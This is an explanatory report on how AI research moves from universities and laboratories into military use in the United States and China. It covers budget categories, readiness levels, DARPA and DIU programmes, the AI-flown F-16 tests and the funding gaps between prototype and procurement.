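# How AI research reaches military use in the United States and China

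## The stages from research to military use, and who runs them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find and rank targets, help steer drones and manage supplies. Much of the research behind these uses began in universities and technology companies, and it reaches the military through grants, contracts, purchases and published papers. In the United States the main customer is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the executive branch has also called the Department of War since September 2025. In China it is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Communist Party. The stages are roughly the same in both countries, but different kinds of organization run them.

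### From an idea to regular use

A program that finds warships in pictures can pass through five stages. Basic research seeks general knowledge with no product in mind, such as how a neural network learns to recognize shapes. Applied research directs that knowledge at a known need, such as finding out whether such a network can pick out a ship in a crowded harbour. A prototype is a working model that its builders test on real or realistic equipment to learn whether it is feasible and useful. Procurement means buying the finished product in quantity, along with the licences and support that software needs. Adoption means that military units use it regularly, which may happen years after the purchase or never. Pentagon officials call the handover from developer to paying user "transition". Many prototypes stall just before it, in the "valley of death" between research money and procurement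 money.

The Pentagon's budget for research, development, test and evaluation gives each kind of work a code from 6.1 to 6.8, and budget tables call these categories budget activities 1 to 8. The descriptions below condense the official definitions reproduced in Sargent's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022). The funding figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The last column shows the president's April 2026 request, which is not law.

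| Code | Kind of work | What the money pays for | Readiness level | 2025, $bn | 2027 request, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | General knowledge, no product in mind | about 1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Possible solutions to broad military needs | about 2–4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and early prototypes for experiments | 4–6 | 9.8 | 17.4 |
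| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes in realistic operating conditions | about 6–7 | 35.7 | 103.8 |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering and testing before full production | about 7–8 | 23.9 | 48.3 |
| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, laboratory upkeep, studies | none | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in service or cleared for production | about 9 | 51.4 | 132.8 |
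| 6.8 | Software and digital pilot programmes | Building, buying and running software from one budget | none | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The budget regulation gives readiness levels (explained below) only for 6.3. The other pairings are approximate and come from comparing the two sets of definitions.

Research in the everyday sense is a small part of this. The Pentagon groups codes 6.1 to 6.3 as "science and technology", which accounted for 13% of research and development money in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In the 2027 request, the share is about 7.5%. Most of the growth is in later stages, and much of it is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had $226 million in 2026 and accounts for $54.6 billion of the 2027 prototype request. All but $1 billion of that depends on Congress voting "mandatory" funds outside the annual appropriations acts.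 Procurement has its own appropriation, for which the administration requested another $413.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

Research on one subject can be at several stages at once. In 2026 the Army had separate budget lines for AI and machine learning in basic research ($17.0 million), applied research ($13.7 million) and advanced technology development ($37.5 million). The 2027 request has no money under any of the three names. That is weak evidence that the Army has stopped the work, because the Pentagon often merges and renames budget lines. The same document shows one agency replacing all its research lines between 2025 and 2026. These changes are a good reason to distrust any total for "AI spending" compiled by searching budget titles.

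Software also fits the sequence badly. A tank design is more or less finished when production starts, whereas programmers keep changing an AI system for as long as it is in use. Code 6.8, which the Pentagon added in its 2021 budget request, allows the same funds to cover development, purchase and operation. It still makes up less than 1% of the 2027 total.

### Readiness levels

Besides these codes, which classify spending, engineers use technology readiness levels to rate the technology itself from 1 to 9. According to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), NASA developed the scale in the 1970s and the Pentagon formally endorsed it in 2001, after congressional auditors had found that immature technology made weapons programmes late and costly.

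For software, level 1 is published research and general algorithms. At level 3, separate components work in a laboratory on partly representative data, and at level 4 they work together. At level 5, they run on realistic problems and on the kind of processor the final system will use. At level 6, a prototype handles full-scale problems while partly connected to existing systems, and at level 7 it runs in an operational setting. Level 8 is the finished and tested system. Level 9 is a system that has succeeded in real missions and has engineers to maintain it.

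Levels 5 and 6 require technology to work in a "relevant environment", which means conditions that reproduce the most important and most stressful parts of real use. A few demonstrations in good weather do not count. Under US law, a major programme cannot pass Milestone B, the decision to begin full engineering development, until an official certifies that its technology has worked in such an environment. According to the guidebook, the technology should reach level 7 by Milestone C, the decision to begin production.

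An experiment with warship images illustrates how much a model's performance can drop between a laboratory and a relevant environment. For *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) trained a standard detection model on a public dataset, probably from ShanghaiTech University, of 608 images of American and allied warships with the radars and missile launchers marked. They scored it from 0 to 1, with penalties for missed objects and false alarms. The model scored 0.93 on held-back images from the same collection, 0.45 on a computer-generated destroyer at sea, and 0.34 from near-overhead angles like a satellite's. In readiness terms, it did respectably at level 3 or 4 but much worse in tests closer to level 5. The researchers thought it unlikely that any military would field such a model, but considered it a strong starting point for a better one.

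Even level 9 describes only the technology. It does not tell anyone how many units have the system or whether they like it.

### Dual-use technology, spin-off and spin-on

Ship detection is dual-use, meaning it has civilian and military applications. The same methods can detect destroyers, illegal fishing boats, and ships evading sanctions.

Civilian use of defence research is called "spin-off", and the reverse is called "spin-on". The standard examples of spin-off are the internet, which grew out of a Pentagon research network, and satellite navigation. For much of the Cold War, policymakers thought mainly about spin-off, because governments paid for a large part of the most advanced electronics and were often the first customers for them.

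That changed as civilian markets outgrew military ones. Dew and Lewis (2022), in *System-on-System Competition in Defense Innovation*, write that the Pentagon can set the terms for major weapons, such as fighter aircraft, because the few contractors that make them depend on it, but that it is one large customer among dozens for dual-use technology. They cite an estimate that the six biggest defence contractors invested $6 billion in research and development in 2019, against $70 billion for the six biggest information technology firms. The $6 billion excludes government-funded development, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still large enough that the technology firms set the direction. Dew and Lewis add that the Pentagon is often a poor customer because it asks for unusual features, buys in small volumes and takes a long time to sign contracts.

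AI is now mostly a case of spin-on, partly because companies have more money and partly because the same general methods serve many purposes. A firm that improves image recognition for shoppers or language models for office workers also does much of the work needed for military use. Gupta and colleagues even say that undergraduates often learn on more advanced AI tools than the world's best militaries have. They argue that researchers publish new methods and code almost at once, so users differ mainly in their data, testing and engineering. This was a fair description of computer vision in 2024, but it fits the strongest language models less well. Their developers keep the trained models and many of the methods private, so a military that wants them has to reach an agreement with a company.

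Defence money still pays for a good deal of advanced AI research at American universities, and solutions to some military problems, such as recognizing a particular radar or navigating under jamming, have few civilian buyers.

### The main organizations

On the American side five kinds of body matter most:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies to attempt risky research. Its 2027 request is $5.04 billion, all of it in codes 6.1 to 6.3 except $113 million for management.
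- The service research offices (the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Army Research Office) award grants, chiefly for basic research.
- The service laboratories, such as the Naval Research Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory, employ their own scientists and also manage money for outside work.
- The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) finds commercial products and pays for prototypes that adapt them to military needs. Its main line in the 2027 request is $523 million.
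- The Chief Digital and AI Office runs AI software for the whole department. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

China's counterparts belong more closely to the state:

- The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, has an Equipment Development Department for weapons development and purchasing, and a Science and Technology Commission for longer-range research. Western analysts often compare the commission with DARPA.
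- The defence conglomerates are state-owned groups with their own research institutes and factories. China Electronics Technology Group works on radar and electronics, for instance, and Norinco on land weapons.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a civilian state body with more than a hundred institutes, which do basic and applied research, some of it for military customers.
- The defence universities include the National University of Defense Technology, which is part of the PLA, and seven civilian universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence".

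The two lists correspond only loosely. A Chinese conglomerate may carry a project from research to production, while DARPA owns no factory and has to find someone else to buy what it has funded. China also does not publish its defence research spending by stage. Gupta and colleagues note that two civilian programmes, the National Natural Science Foundation and the National Key R&D Programs, fund many academic AI projects, and that analysts believe PLA money also passes through them. If so, it is hard to tell a grant's purpose from its civilian label.

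The American organization has also been changing. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put six innovation bodies, including DARPA, DIU and the AI office, under a single chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* promises companies a clearer path to working with the department. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, DIU integrates commercial technology, DARPA develops technology that only a military would want, and the Strategic Capabilities Office works on new ways of operating.

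In practice, DIU's acting director reports directly to Hegseth, according to a source cited in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026). DIU has also cut its seven technology portfolios to three, centred on drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", which narrows its role as a general entry point for commercial technology. The AI office's new website names only two officials, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the office's flagship command and intelligence software, which Palantir built.

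### Inventing, buying and using

A country can invent a technology and fail to buy it, or buy it and fail to use it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, offered an explanation, adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. The money needed depends on the cost of each unit and whether civilian markets share the expense. Organizational change means how far a force has to rearrange its units, careers, training and idea of its own job. Horowitz expected this to be hardest for old organizations that define their purpose narrowly and rarely experiment. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both money and organizational change, and few navies mastered them.

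With spin-on, civilian customers have already paid for most of the development, so cost excludes fewer states and organization becomes the tighter limit. Dew and Lewis infer that cheap commercial technology tends to favour challengers such as China over an established power that has invested heavily in older equipment. However, they say the established power gains if the new technology makes its existing ships and aircraft more valuable and it manages to integrate the two. AI could favour challengers or make existing equipment more valuable.

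Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, makes a related argument that countries gain more from spreading a technology widely than from making the breakthroughs. Ding calls judging a technological contest by who makes the breakthroughs the "innovation fallacy." Ding's fullest historical evidence, though, concerns economies during past industrial revolutions. Firms in an economy can copy one another or go bankrupt, but an army faces neither pressure in peacetime. Wide use of AI in American business might therefore help the American military less than the argument suggests, unless the military can adopt the skills and habits of business as well as the software.

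*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) illustrates why sceptics expect the military to adopt AI slowly. The US Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the present one in June 2025, and changing how the force fights should take longer. Some uses of AI require less change. Maven, for example, speeds up work that targeting staffs were already doing, and its use has spread quickly. Steckler reports an intelligence official's estimate that Maven's image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. These figures come from one official and measure targets processed, not results in war. Steckler expects much slower progress with large numbers of autonomous drones, which would need new doctrine, units, training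 and supply chains.

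## How the Pentagon funds AI research at universities and laboratories

Universities received nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Military laboratories and companies received most of the rest. The Air Force's main basic research budget line funds all three, according to *Defense Research Sciences*, HigherGov's commercial summary of budget documents. University AI researchers usually get the money either through a grant from a military service's research office, which leaves them a good deal of freedom, or through a DARPA programme, which has set goals and an end date.

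### One grant, from need to user

In 2009, Pentagon research officials were looking for machine vision that could watch a wide area without losing detail, which surveillance cameras cannot do. A monkey's eye takes in the whole scene and points the fovea, the small central area of the retina where vision is sharpest, at whatever matters. Officials thought this worth copying and made it a topic in that year's call for the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which pays teams from several universities to do basic research. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examine this call and many others in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*.

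A research topic usually starts with a programme officer, a scientist who manages one field for the Army, Navy or Air Force research office. The officer hears what military laboratories and commands lack, follows the academic literature, and drafts a topic that connects those needs to current research. Senior officials choose among the drafts, and the offices post the chosen topics on grants.gov, the US government's public site for funding calls.

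Professors first send a white paper of a few pages, and a program officer tells them whether a full proposal is worth writing. Government scientists judge the full proposals, mainly on scientific merit and relevance to the military's mission. A winning team in the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) typically gets about $7.5 million over five years, with the last two years at the Pentagon's option. The universities, not the professors, sign the agreements, and they spend the money on students, staff, equipment and overhead.

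The team then reports yearly and meets its programme officer. Otherwise it works much like any academic group, presenting papers at ordinary conferences and often releasing its code. Under a 1985 presidential directive, agencies are to leave the results of unclassified fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Universities add their own rules. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, requires freedom to publish by default, but it allows restricted military work in semi-autonomous units and, by exception, in academic departments.

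Nobody is obliged to use the results of the research. The programme officer may introduce the team to a service laboratory that has money for applied research, or a student may start a company and seek a small-business award. Some calls for proposals plan for this transition to applied work. The Army, for example, offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", meaning networked sensors and devices for combat, with a separate "Enhanced Program" for applied work. Often the military mainly gains trained people. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, one of the Pentagon's most generous basic research awards, aims in part to train students for the defence workforce.

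### How a DARPA programme differs

In March 2010, DARPA sought a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles through its Mind's Eye programme. The camera would recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and send a text alert with the relevant video. DARPA also wanted it to infer things it had not seen. For example, if someone carries a box into a building and comes out without it, the box is probably still inside. The agency hired twelve research teams to work on the recognition software and three companies to work out how to fit it to a vehicle.

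A programme manager runs each DARPA programme. Managers usually come from a university, a company or the armed forces and stay for three to five years. To get money, they have to persuade DARPA's leaders by answering questions that George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s, drew up. The questions include what the programme is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, who would care if it worked, and what tests would show progress midway and at the end.

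DARPA then pays several teams to work on the same problem in phases, often of 12 to 24 months. Each phase ends in a test against numerical targets. A team that misses them can lose its funding, and the agency can stop the whole programme. The service research offices rarely work this way. Their programme officers may stay for decades and renew promising work several times. A MURI team that finds something unexpected about primate vision can follow it up, whereas a Mind's Eye team had to get better at recognizing a fixed list of actions.

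Deadlines and tests do not guarantee a result. In September 2022, DARPA asked for proposals on much the same problem under a new name, Environment-driven Conceptual Learning, this time for software that would learn by working with a human analyst. Widder and colleagues suggest that DARPA may have been admitting how limited the earlier approach was. That seems right, although some of the research may have been useful elsewhere.

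Testing can also change an academic field. In an earlier study, Gururaja and colleagues found that researchers in natural language processing changed how they worked when defence agencies moved from long-term funding to shared benchmarks, on which teams compete for the best score.

### Sixty years of defence money for AI

DARPA began in 1958 as ARPA and opened a computing research office in 1962 under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In 1963, the office gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2 million for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon soon received ARPA money too. Licklider preferred to pick good people and let them choose their problems. Today, research grants from the military services are closer to this approach than DARPA's funding is.

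In late 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, which barred the Pentagon from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but ARPA's managers continued to ask for research with nearer-term military uses. The shortage of AI money in the 1970s is often blamed on the amendment, but disappointing results, especially in speech recognition, also contributed a lot.

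DARPA's funding for AI research returned in 1983 with the Strategic Computing initiative, on which the agency spent about $1 billion over a decade. It promised the Army a driverless vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system for managing battles. The vehicle could follow roads, but only at low speed, and it never became a usable scout. DARPA had wound down the initiative by 1993.

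In late 1990, as American forces moved to the Persian Gulf, DARPA-funded researchers built the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) in a few weeks. It helped planners schedule transport for as many as 50,000 people, vehicles and pieces of cargo. DARPA officials later said that DART alone had repaid thirty years of investment in AI. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, but the program reached users very quickly, helped by the fact that a war had given planners an urgent problem and that DART sped up work they already did.

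DARPA tried prizes next. Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and in March 2004 the agency's Grand Challenge offered $1 million to the team whose driverless car finished a desert course of about 140 miles fastest. The best car drove a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five cars finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won $2 million. The Grand Challenge succeeded as research, but its first large customers were civilian. Several leading contestants went to Google and started its self-driving car project, while the military missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin.

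### What officials ask researchers for

Widder and colleagues examined what the Pentagon asks of academics, and particularly whether "basic" research is as remote from war as the label implies. They started with 46,175 funding calls from grants.gov, including 9,292 from the Pentagon. They kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents dated from late 2007 to late 2023. They then used software to search the text, group recurring calls with nearly identical titles, and sort passages into forty topics.

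The findings are qualitative. The researchers followed three basic research programmes over time: MURI, the Vannevar Bush fellowships, and Minerva, a social science programme that the Pentagon closed in 2025. They also searched DARPA's funding calls for "AI", found 101 results from 2010 to 2023, and discussed those that mentioned both AI and an expected use in battle.

The Pentagon's calls for basic research often mention military purposes. The 2024 Vannevar Bush call invites "blue sky" research without specific applications in mind, but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army programme for historically Black colleges lists aiming artillery as a possible use of laser sensing. Navy and Air Force officials ask for basic and applied research together in some calls and barely distinguish between them.

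Widder and colleagues also identify a recurring argument that they call "one small problem". Officials praise a method, point out that it fails under realistic conditions, and offer money to fix the failure. In 2021, for example, officials praised reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems.

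The subjects favored in the calls also changed. Control theory was prominent in the late 2000s, and network science and big data replaced it around 2012. In 2017 and 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), and several calls excluded it. By 2024, AI appeared in the fellowship's topics on mathematics, neuroscience and materials. In 2016, the neuroscience topic had included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. In later versions, the interfaces were meant to connect soldiers to AI systems.

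Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, began applying deep learning to drone video in 2017. Widder and colleagues conclude that the Pentagon considered deep learning wholly unsuitable for military problems until about 2020. That may be true of the three programmes they studied, but it is not true of the Pentagon as a whole, since a basic research office and an intelligence office can evidently disagree about the same technology.

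The study has other limits. The researchers say they did not aim for a statistical survey, so they cannot say what share of calls mentions weapons. They chose the DARPA examples partly because those calls mention battle, so the examples help show what DARPA hopes to do but not how common those goals are. The most important limit is that calls are written before the research is done, and the researchers did not study which proposals won, what the winners did, or whether any military unit used the results. A professor might add a paragraph on artillery to a proposal and then do the same research that a civilian agency would have funded.

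### Does basic research enlist its researchers?

Widder and colleagues argue that Pentagon funding "enlists" academics, a word they chose because it also describes military recruiting. To win money, researchers learn to describe their problems as the Pentagon would, and some come to think of them that way. Calling the work "basic" research then lets them avoid asking what it is for. In debating the ethics of military money, Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists have distinguished weapons from other research. They counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as other research because the university had not mounted weapons on it.

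In this account, the Pentagon and academic researchers influence each other. New techniques appear in its funding calls soon after they become popular among academics, so researchers also get the Pentagon to support their own interests.

Defenders of the funding reply that openly published basic research serves everyone. A better method for recognizing objects is as available to a hospital as to an air force, and a military that pays for it gains no exclusive right to it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) partly supports this reply, although it opposes the unchecked spread of autonomous weapons and calls for universities to oversee military-funded AI research more closely and openly. It warns governments against restricting basic AI research, because many algorithms are inherently dual-use and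 restrictions would damage international science. It favors regulating explicit weapons research and military datasets instead.

Anyone can use openly published research, but the Pentagon still influences which problems are studied by choosing what to fund. If it pays for vision systems that spot unusual behaviour at checkpoints, for example, researchers may write fewer papers on some problem that only hospitals have. How much this matters depends on what the same researchers would have done with other money, which cannot be learned from the Pentagon's calls for proposals. The history of deep learning suggests that the Pentagon's influence has limits. Universities and technology companies made the method central to the field while some of the Pentagon's basic research officials were refusing to fund it.

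Widder and colleagues are persuasive on the narrower point that a researcher who takes money from these programmes cannot fairly claim not to have known that the sponsor hoped for military uses. But this is a claim about responsibility, and it would hold even if the military never used any of the research.

### The current budget

Funding for defence basic research is shrinking while total research and development funding grows. For 2026, Congress appropriated $2.35 billion for basic research, and the Pentagon added $49.5 million from the previous year's reconciliation act, a budget law outside the annual appropriations. The 2027 request is about 9% below the $2.35 billion appropriation.

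The proposed cut would fall mostly on the services. According to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026), the Army would lose $129 million (about a quarter of its basic research money), the Navy $71 million and the Air Force $20 million. DARPA's basic research line would grow from $345 million to $388 million, according to the Department of War budget table. If Congress agreed, total basic research funding would shrink, and a larger share of it would go through DARPA's short programmes, which have tests and deadlines, and less through the service research offices, which give researchers more time.

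According to the official table, combined funding for basic research, applied research and advanced technology development would fall about 8%, from $27.8 billion in 2026, counting reconciliation money, to $25.7 billion. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) reported a much larger fall of $4.5 billion, which the table does not support.

It is much harder to say how much of this is for AI. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024, but that figure included much more than academic research. Budget titles don't help much, because DARPA funds AI under vague names such as "Emerging Opportunities". The clearest growth is in development. Alpha-1, a budget line for the AI office's shared data and software tools, had $49 million in 2025 and $646 million in 2026, and the 2027 request is $1.47 billion.

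On 23 November 2026, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Congress still had to agree on defence appropriations for the fiscal year that began on 1 October. The House bill has $221 billion for research, development and testing, $2.2 billion more than the regular request, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate bill has $203 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Both totals include upgrades to weapons already in service, so they are a poor guide to funding for university grants. Congress has given basic research more than the White House requested before, providing $2.6 billion for 2020 when the request was about $2.3 billion.

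Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, also said that Congress had run out of time for another reconciliation bill. Without one, basic research would lose none of its 2027 request, which is entirely in the regular budget. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would lose nearly all the money requested for it, but the Senate bill includes $3 billion in regular funding for the group instead.

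### From a simulated dogfight to a real F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme shows how far the agency can take AI research and how long that takes. DARPA announced the programme in 2019 and used a contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to attract developers. Eight teams built programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters. In the final in August 2020, a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's program and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five fights to none. Heron had trained its program by reinforcement learning over billions of simulated steps.

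The contest was much easier than combat. The programs received the opponent's exact position, the aircraft had only guns, and Heron's program made head-on attacks that safety rules forbid human pilots to practise. The result showed that a program could learn to manoeuvre very well in a simulator, but not whether it could do so in a real aircraft.

In December 2022, AI programs flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School had modified to imitate other aircraft. In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over during the dogfights. The Air Force did not say who won. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A at more than 550 miles an hour while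 it pursued another jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

The next tests removed some of the simulator's advantages. In April 2026, AI programs on the X-62A made 27 intercepts of real airborne targets in eight flights, using an infrared sensor that finds aircraft by their heat (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). This count doesn't give a success rate, but using a real sensor is a considerable step from being told where the enemy is.

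In July, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was also flying a standard F-16 with an added kit. The kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. The Air Force is converting a group of F-16s this way so that researchers no longer depend on a single unusual aircraft. The researchers will use these jets in a successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, for fights among several aircraft beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI dogfights within visual range as routine and fights beyond it as the next step. James Valpiani, the Air Force general who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform and whether pilots could trust it in war.

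Valpiani was due to leave DARPA the same month, and a new manager, Patrick Highland, had already arrived. Terry Wilson of the Air Force Research Laboratory stayed on as deputy. DARPA's short terms bring in new people, but someone has to remember what the last team learned and keep in touch with the military service that might use it.

The Air Force is expected to use this work in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with piloted fighters. Heron's staff came to that project separately, through Shield AI, a larger defence start-up that bought Heron in 2021. The Air Force later picked Shield AI as one of two suppliers of flying software for the prototypes. How much of the program that won in 2020 remains in that software is not public.

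## How a funded prototype becomes equipment in US service

DARPA can pay for an AI program to fly an F-16, but the Air Force has to buy a fleet of such aircraft from its own budget, usually by giving up something else it wanted. Many prototypes that work never find a buyer, and the timing of the federal budget is one of the main reasons.

### Why the money runs out

A research sponsor such as DARPA, a service laboratory or DIU usually manages a prototype with research and development money until it passes its tests, then moves on to another project. A military service must then pay for production with procurement money, or for software licences with operations and maintenance money, which also covers fuel, repairs and training. The officials who control that money often had no part in choosing the prototype, and they planned most of their spending before it was finished.

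Buyers may also doubt that a prototype is finished. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that buyers may want more mature technology than research sponsors will pay to develop, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015). Each side can then regard the remaining work as the other's job. The Navy also still organizes its budgets and buying around traditional ships, submarines and aircraft, and new autonomous vessels compete with these for money, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of another GAO review.

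### A result published in January 2027

Suppose that in January 2027 a university team publishes a better way to recognize camouflaged vehicles, and the Army wants it immediately. The services normally submit their spending plans more than a year before the money arrives, so the Army's plan for fiscal 2028 dates from the summer of 2026. The first regular budget that can include the new method is for fiscal 2029. The Army would submit its plan for that year, called a program objective memorandum, in about the summer of 2027. The defence secretary's staff would review it in the autumn, and the president would send a request to Congress in about February 2028. The Army could first spend new money when fiscal 2029 begins on 1 October 2028, 21 months after publication.

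Congress can add money to the 2028 budget on its own initiative, which could bring the date forward to October 2027. The Pentagon can also move limited sums between existing accounts. A small company can't count on either of these shortcuts.

Congress is more likely to make the wait longer. When it has not passed a budget by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which continues funding at roughly the previous year's level and generally bars new programmes. The resolution for fiscal 2027 lasts until 11 December 2026 and blocks new defence production, according to Smith (2026) in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. More than 150 new military programmes faced delays, according to a Breaking Defense report summarized in *Pentagon Faces Billions in Cuts as CR Delays Over 150 New Programs* (2026). A similar resolution in 2028 would move the Army's first spending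 to mid-December, 23 months after publication. In fiscal 2025, the armed forces spent the whole year under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Another full-year resolution could delay the project until October 2029 unless Congress made an exception for it.

Even this example is too optimistic, because someone must first turn the published research into a prototype. If DIU received proposals in February 2027 and took its average of about 172 days to sign an agreement, work would start in August 2027, and a one-year prototype would be ready in August 2028. If the Army waited for the test results before planning to buy, it would narrowly miss the summer deadline for the 2030 budget. The 2031 budget would supply money in October 2030. The company would have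 to pay its engineers for the 26 months between finishing a working product and the earliest date it could expect a production order.

The Army could avoid most of that wait by reserving production money before the tests. But it would be betting on an unproven product, probably with money that could have bought something already known to work.

### Small-business awards

The Small Business Innovation Research programme is one of the earliest sources of money for a company with a military idea. Federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that spending for the programme. Those that spend at least $1 billion must set aside another 0.45% for a related programme in which small firms work with universities and other research institutions.

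In Phase I, a company gets up to about $300,000 to find out whether its idea is feasible. In Phase II, it gets up to about $2 million to build a prototype. In Phase III, the company sells the product or develops it further with money from outside the programme. An agency can award a Phase III contract without another competition, which saves time. But a company can succeed in both funded phases and still have no customer with the money to buy its product.

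The SBIR and STTR programmes went six months without legal authority. President Trump signed a law on 13 April 2026 that renewed them until 30 September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The law requires closer checks on applicants' foreign ties and, from fiscal 2027, limits how many proposals one company can submit. It also creates "bridge" awards for companies in the "valley of death" between prototype and production, according to GovWin's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorized* (2026).

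A new "strategic breakthrough" award provides up to $30 million. To qualify, a company needs an earlier Phase II award and an equal sum from new private investors or other federal funds. For Pentagon awards, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in a program objective memorandum. This means a future buyer has to plan funding for the technology while the company is still developing it, although Congress can still refuse the money.

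The Congressional Research Service puts the limit on these awards at 0.5% of an agency's small-business innovation funds. On 2022 figures, that would be about $22 million across all federal agencies, less than one award of the maximum size. Agencies will make few large awards unless the limit is looser than this description suggests.

### Other transaction agreements and DIU

An other transaction agreement is easier to sign than a standard contract because it is exempt from most federal procurement rules. A software company, for example, does not need a special accounting system to work under one. If officials chose the company competitively and its prototype succeeds, they can give the company a production contract without a second competition. But the agreement does not provide money for production, and the exemption removes some of the usual oversight.

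DIU built its buying process around these agreements. It publishes a problem, such as how to detect threats inside buildings and other tight spaces, and companies have about ten days to propose solutions in no more than five pages or 15 slides. DIU invites the companies with the best submissions to pitch, asks the winners for full proposals, and aims to sign agreements within 60 to 90 days. Prototypes should take another 12 to 24 months.

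GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) examined how this worked from fiscal 2016 to 2023. DIU missed the 90-day target for 85% of its agreements but kept the target as an ideal. The process still attracts companies that might not otherwise have sold to the military. A project to link government and commercial communications networks drew 132 proposals and led to nine agreements.

DIU's partners, mostly the services and other military organizations, supplied more than 90% of the $1.7 billion committed to its prototypes in those years. One advantage is that a partner that has paid for a prototype has some reason to want it. When a partner had no money immediately available for Harmonious Rook, an AI project that uses commercial data to detect interference with satellite navigation, DIU covered part of the gap. By November 2024, three of the project's four prototypes were supplying data to military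 operations.

In another project, companies finished two small underwater drones for the Navy in 2019. The Navy did not award a production contract for one until 2023, and it had not bought the other by the end of that fiscal year. A project to track cyber threats went more smoothly, and three of its four prototypes led to production awards. U.S. Cyber Command had been ready from the start to pay for both the prototypes and their successors.

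In 2024, Congress gave DIU $589 million in a new budget line for fielding, which let it help pay for products after the prototype stage. The amount was several times DIU's entire budget for the previous year, but still small compared with the procurement budget. A service that accepts a DIU product has to operate and replace it with its own money.

### Formal acquisition programmes

The best way to secure further funding for a prototype is to get it into a formal acquisition programme. The programme starts with an approved military need and technology that has passed the required reviews. It has its own manager, a budget line and several years of planned spending, and it should deliver equipment in quantity, along with spare parts and training.

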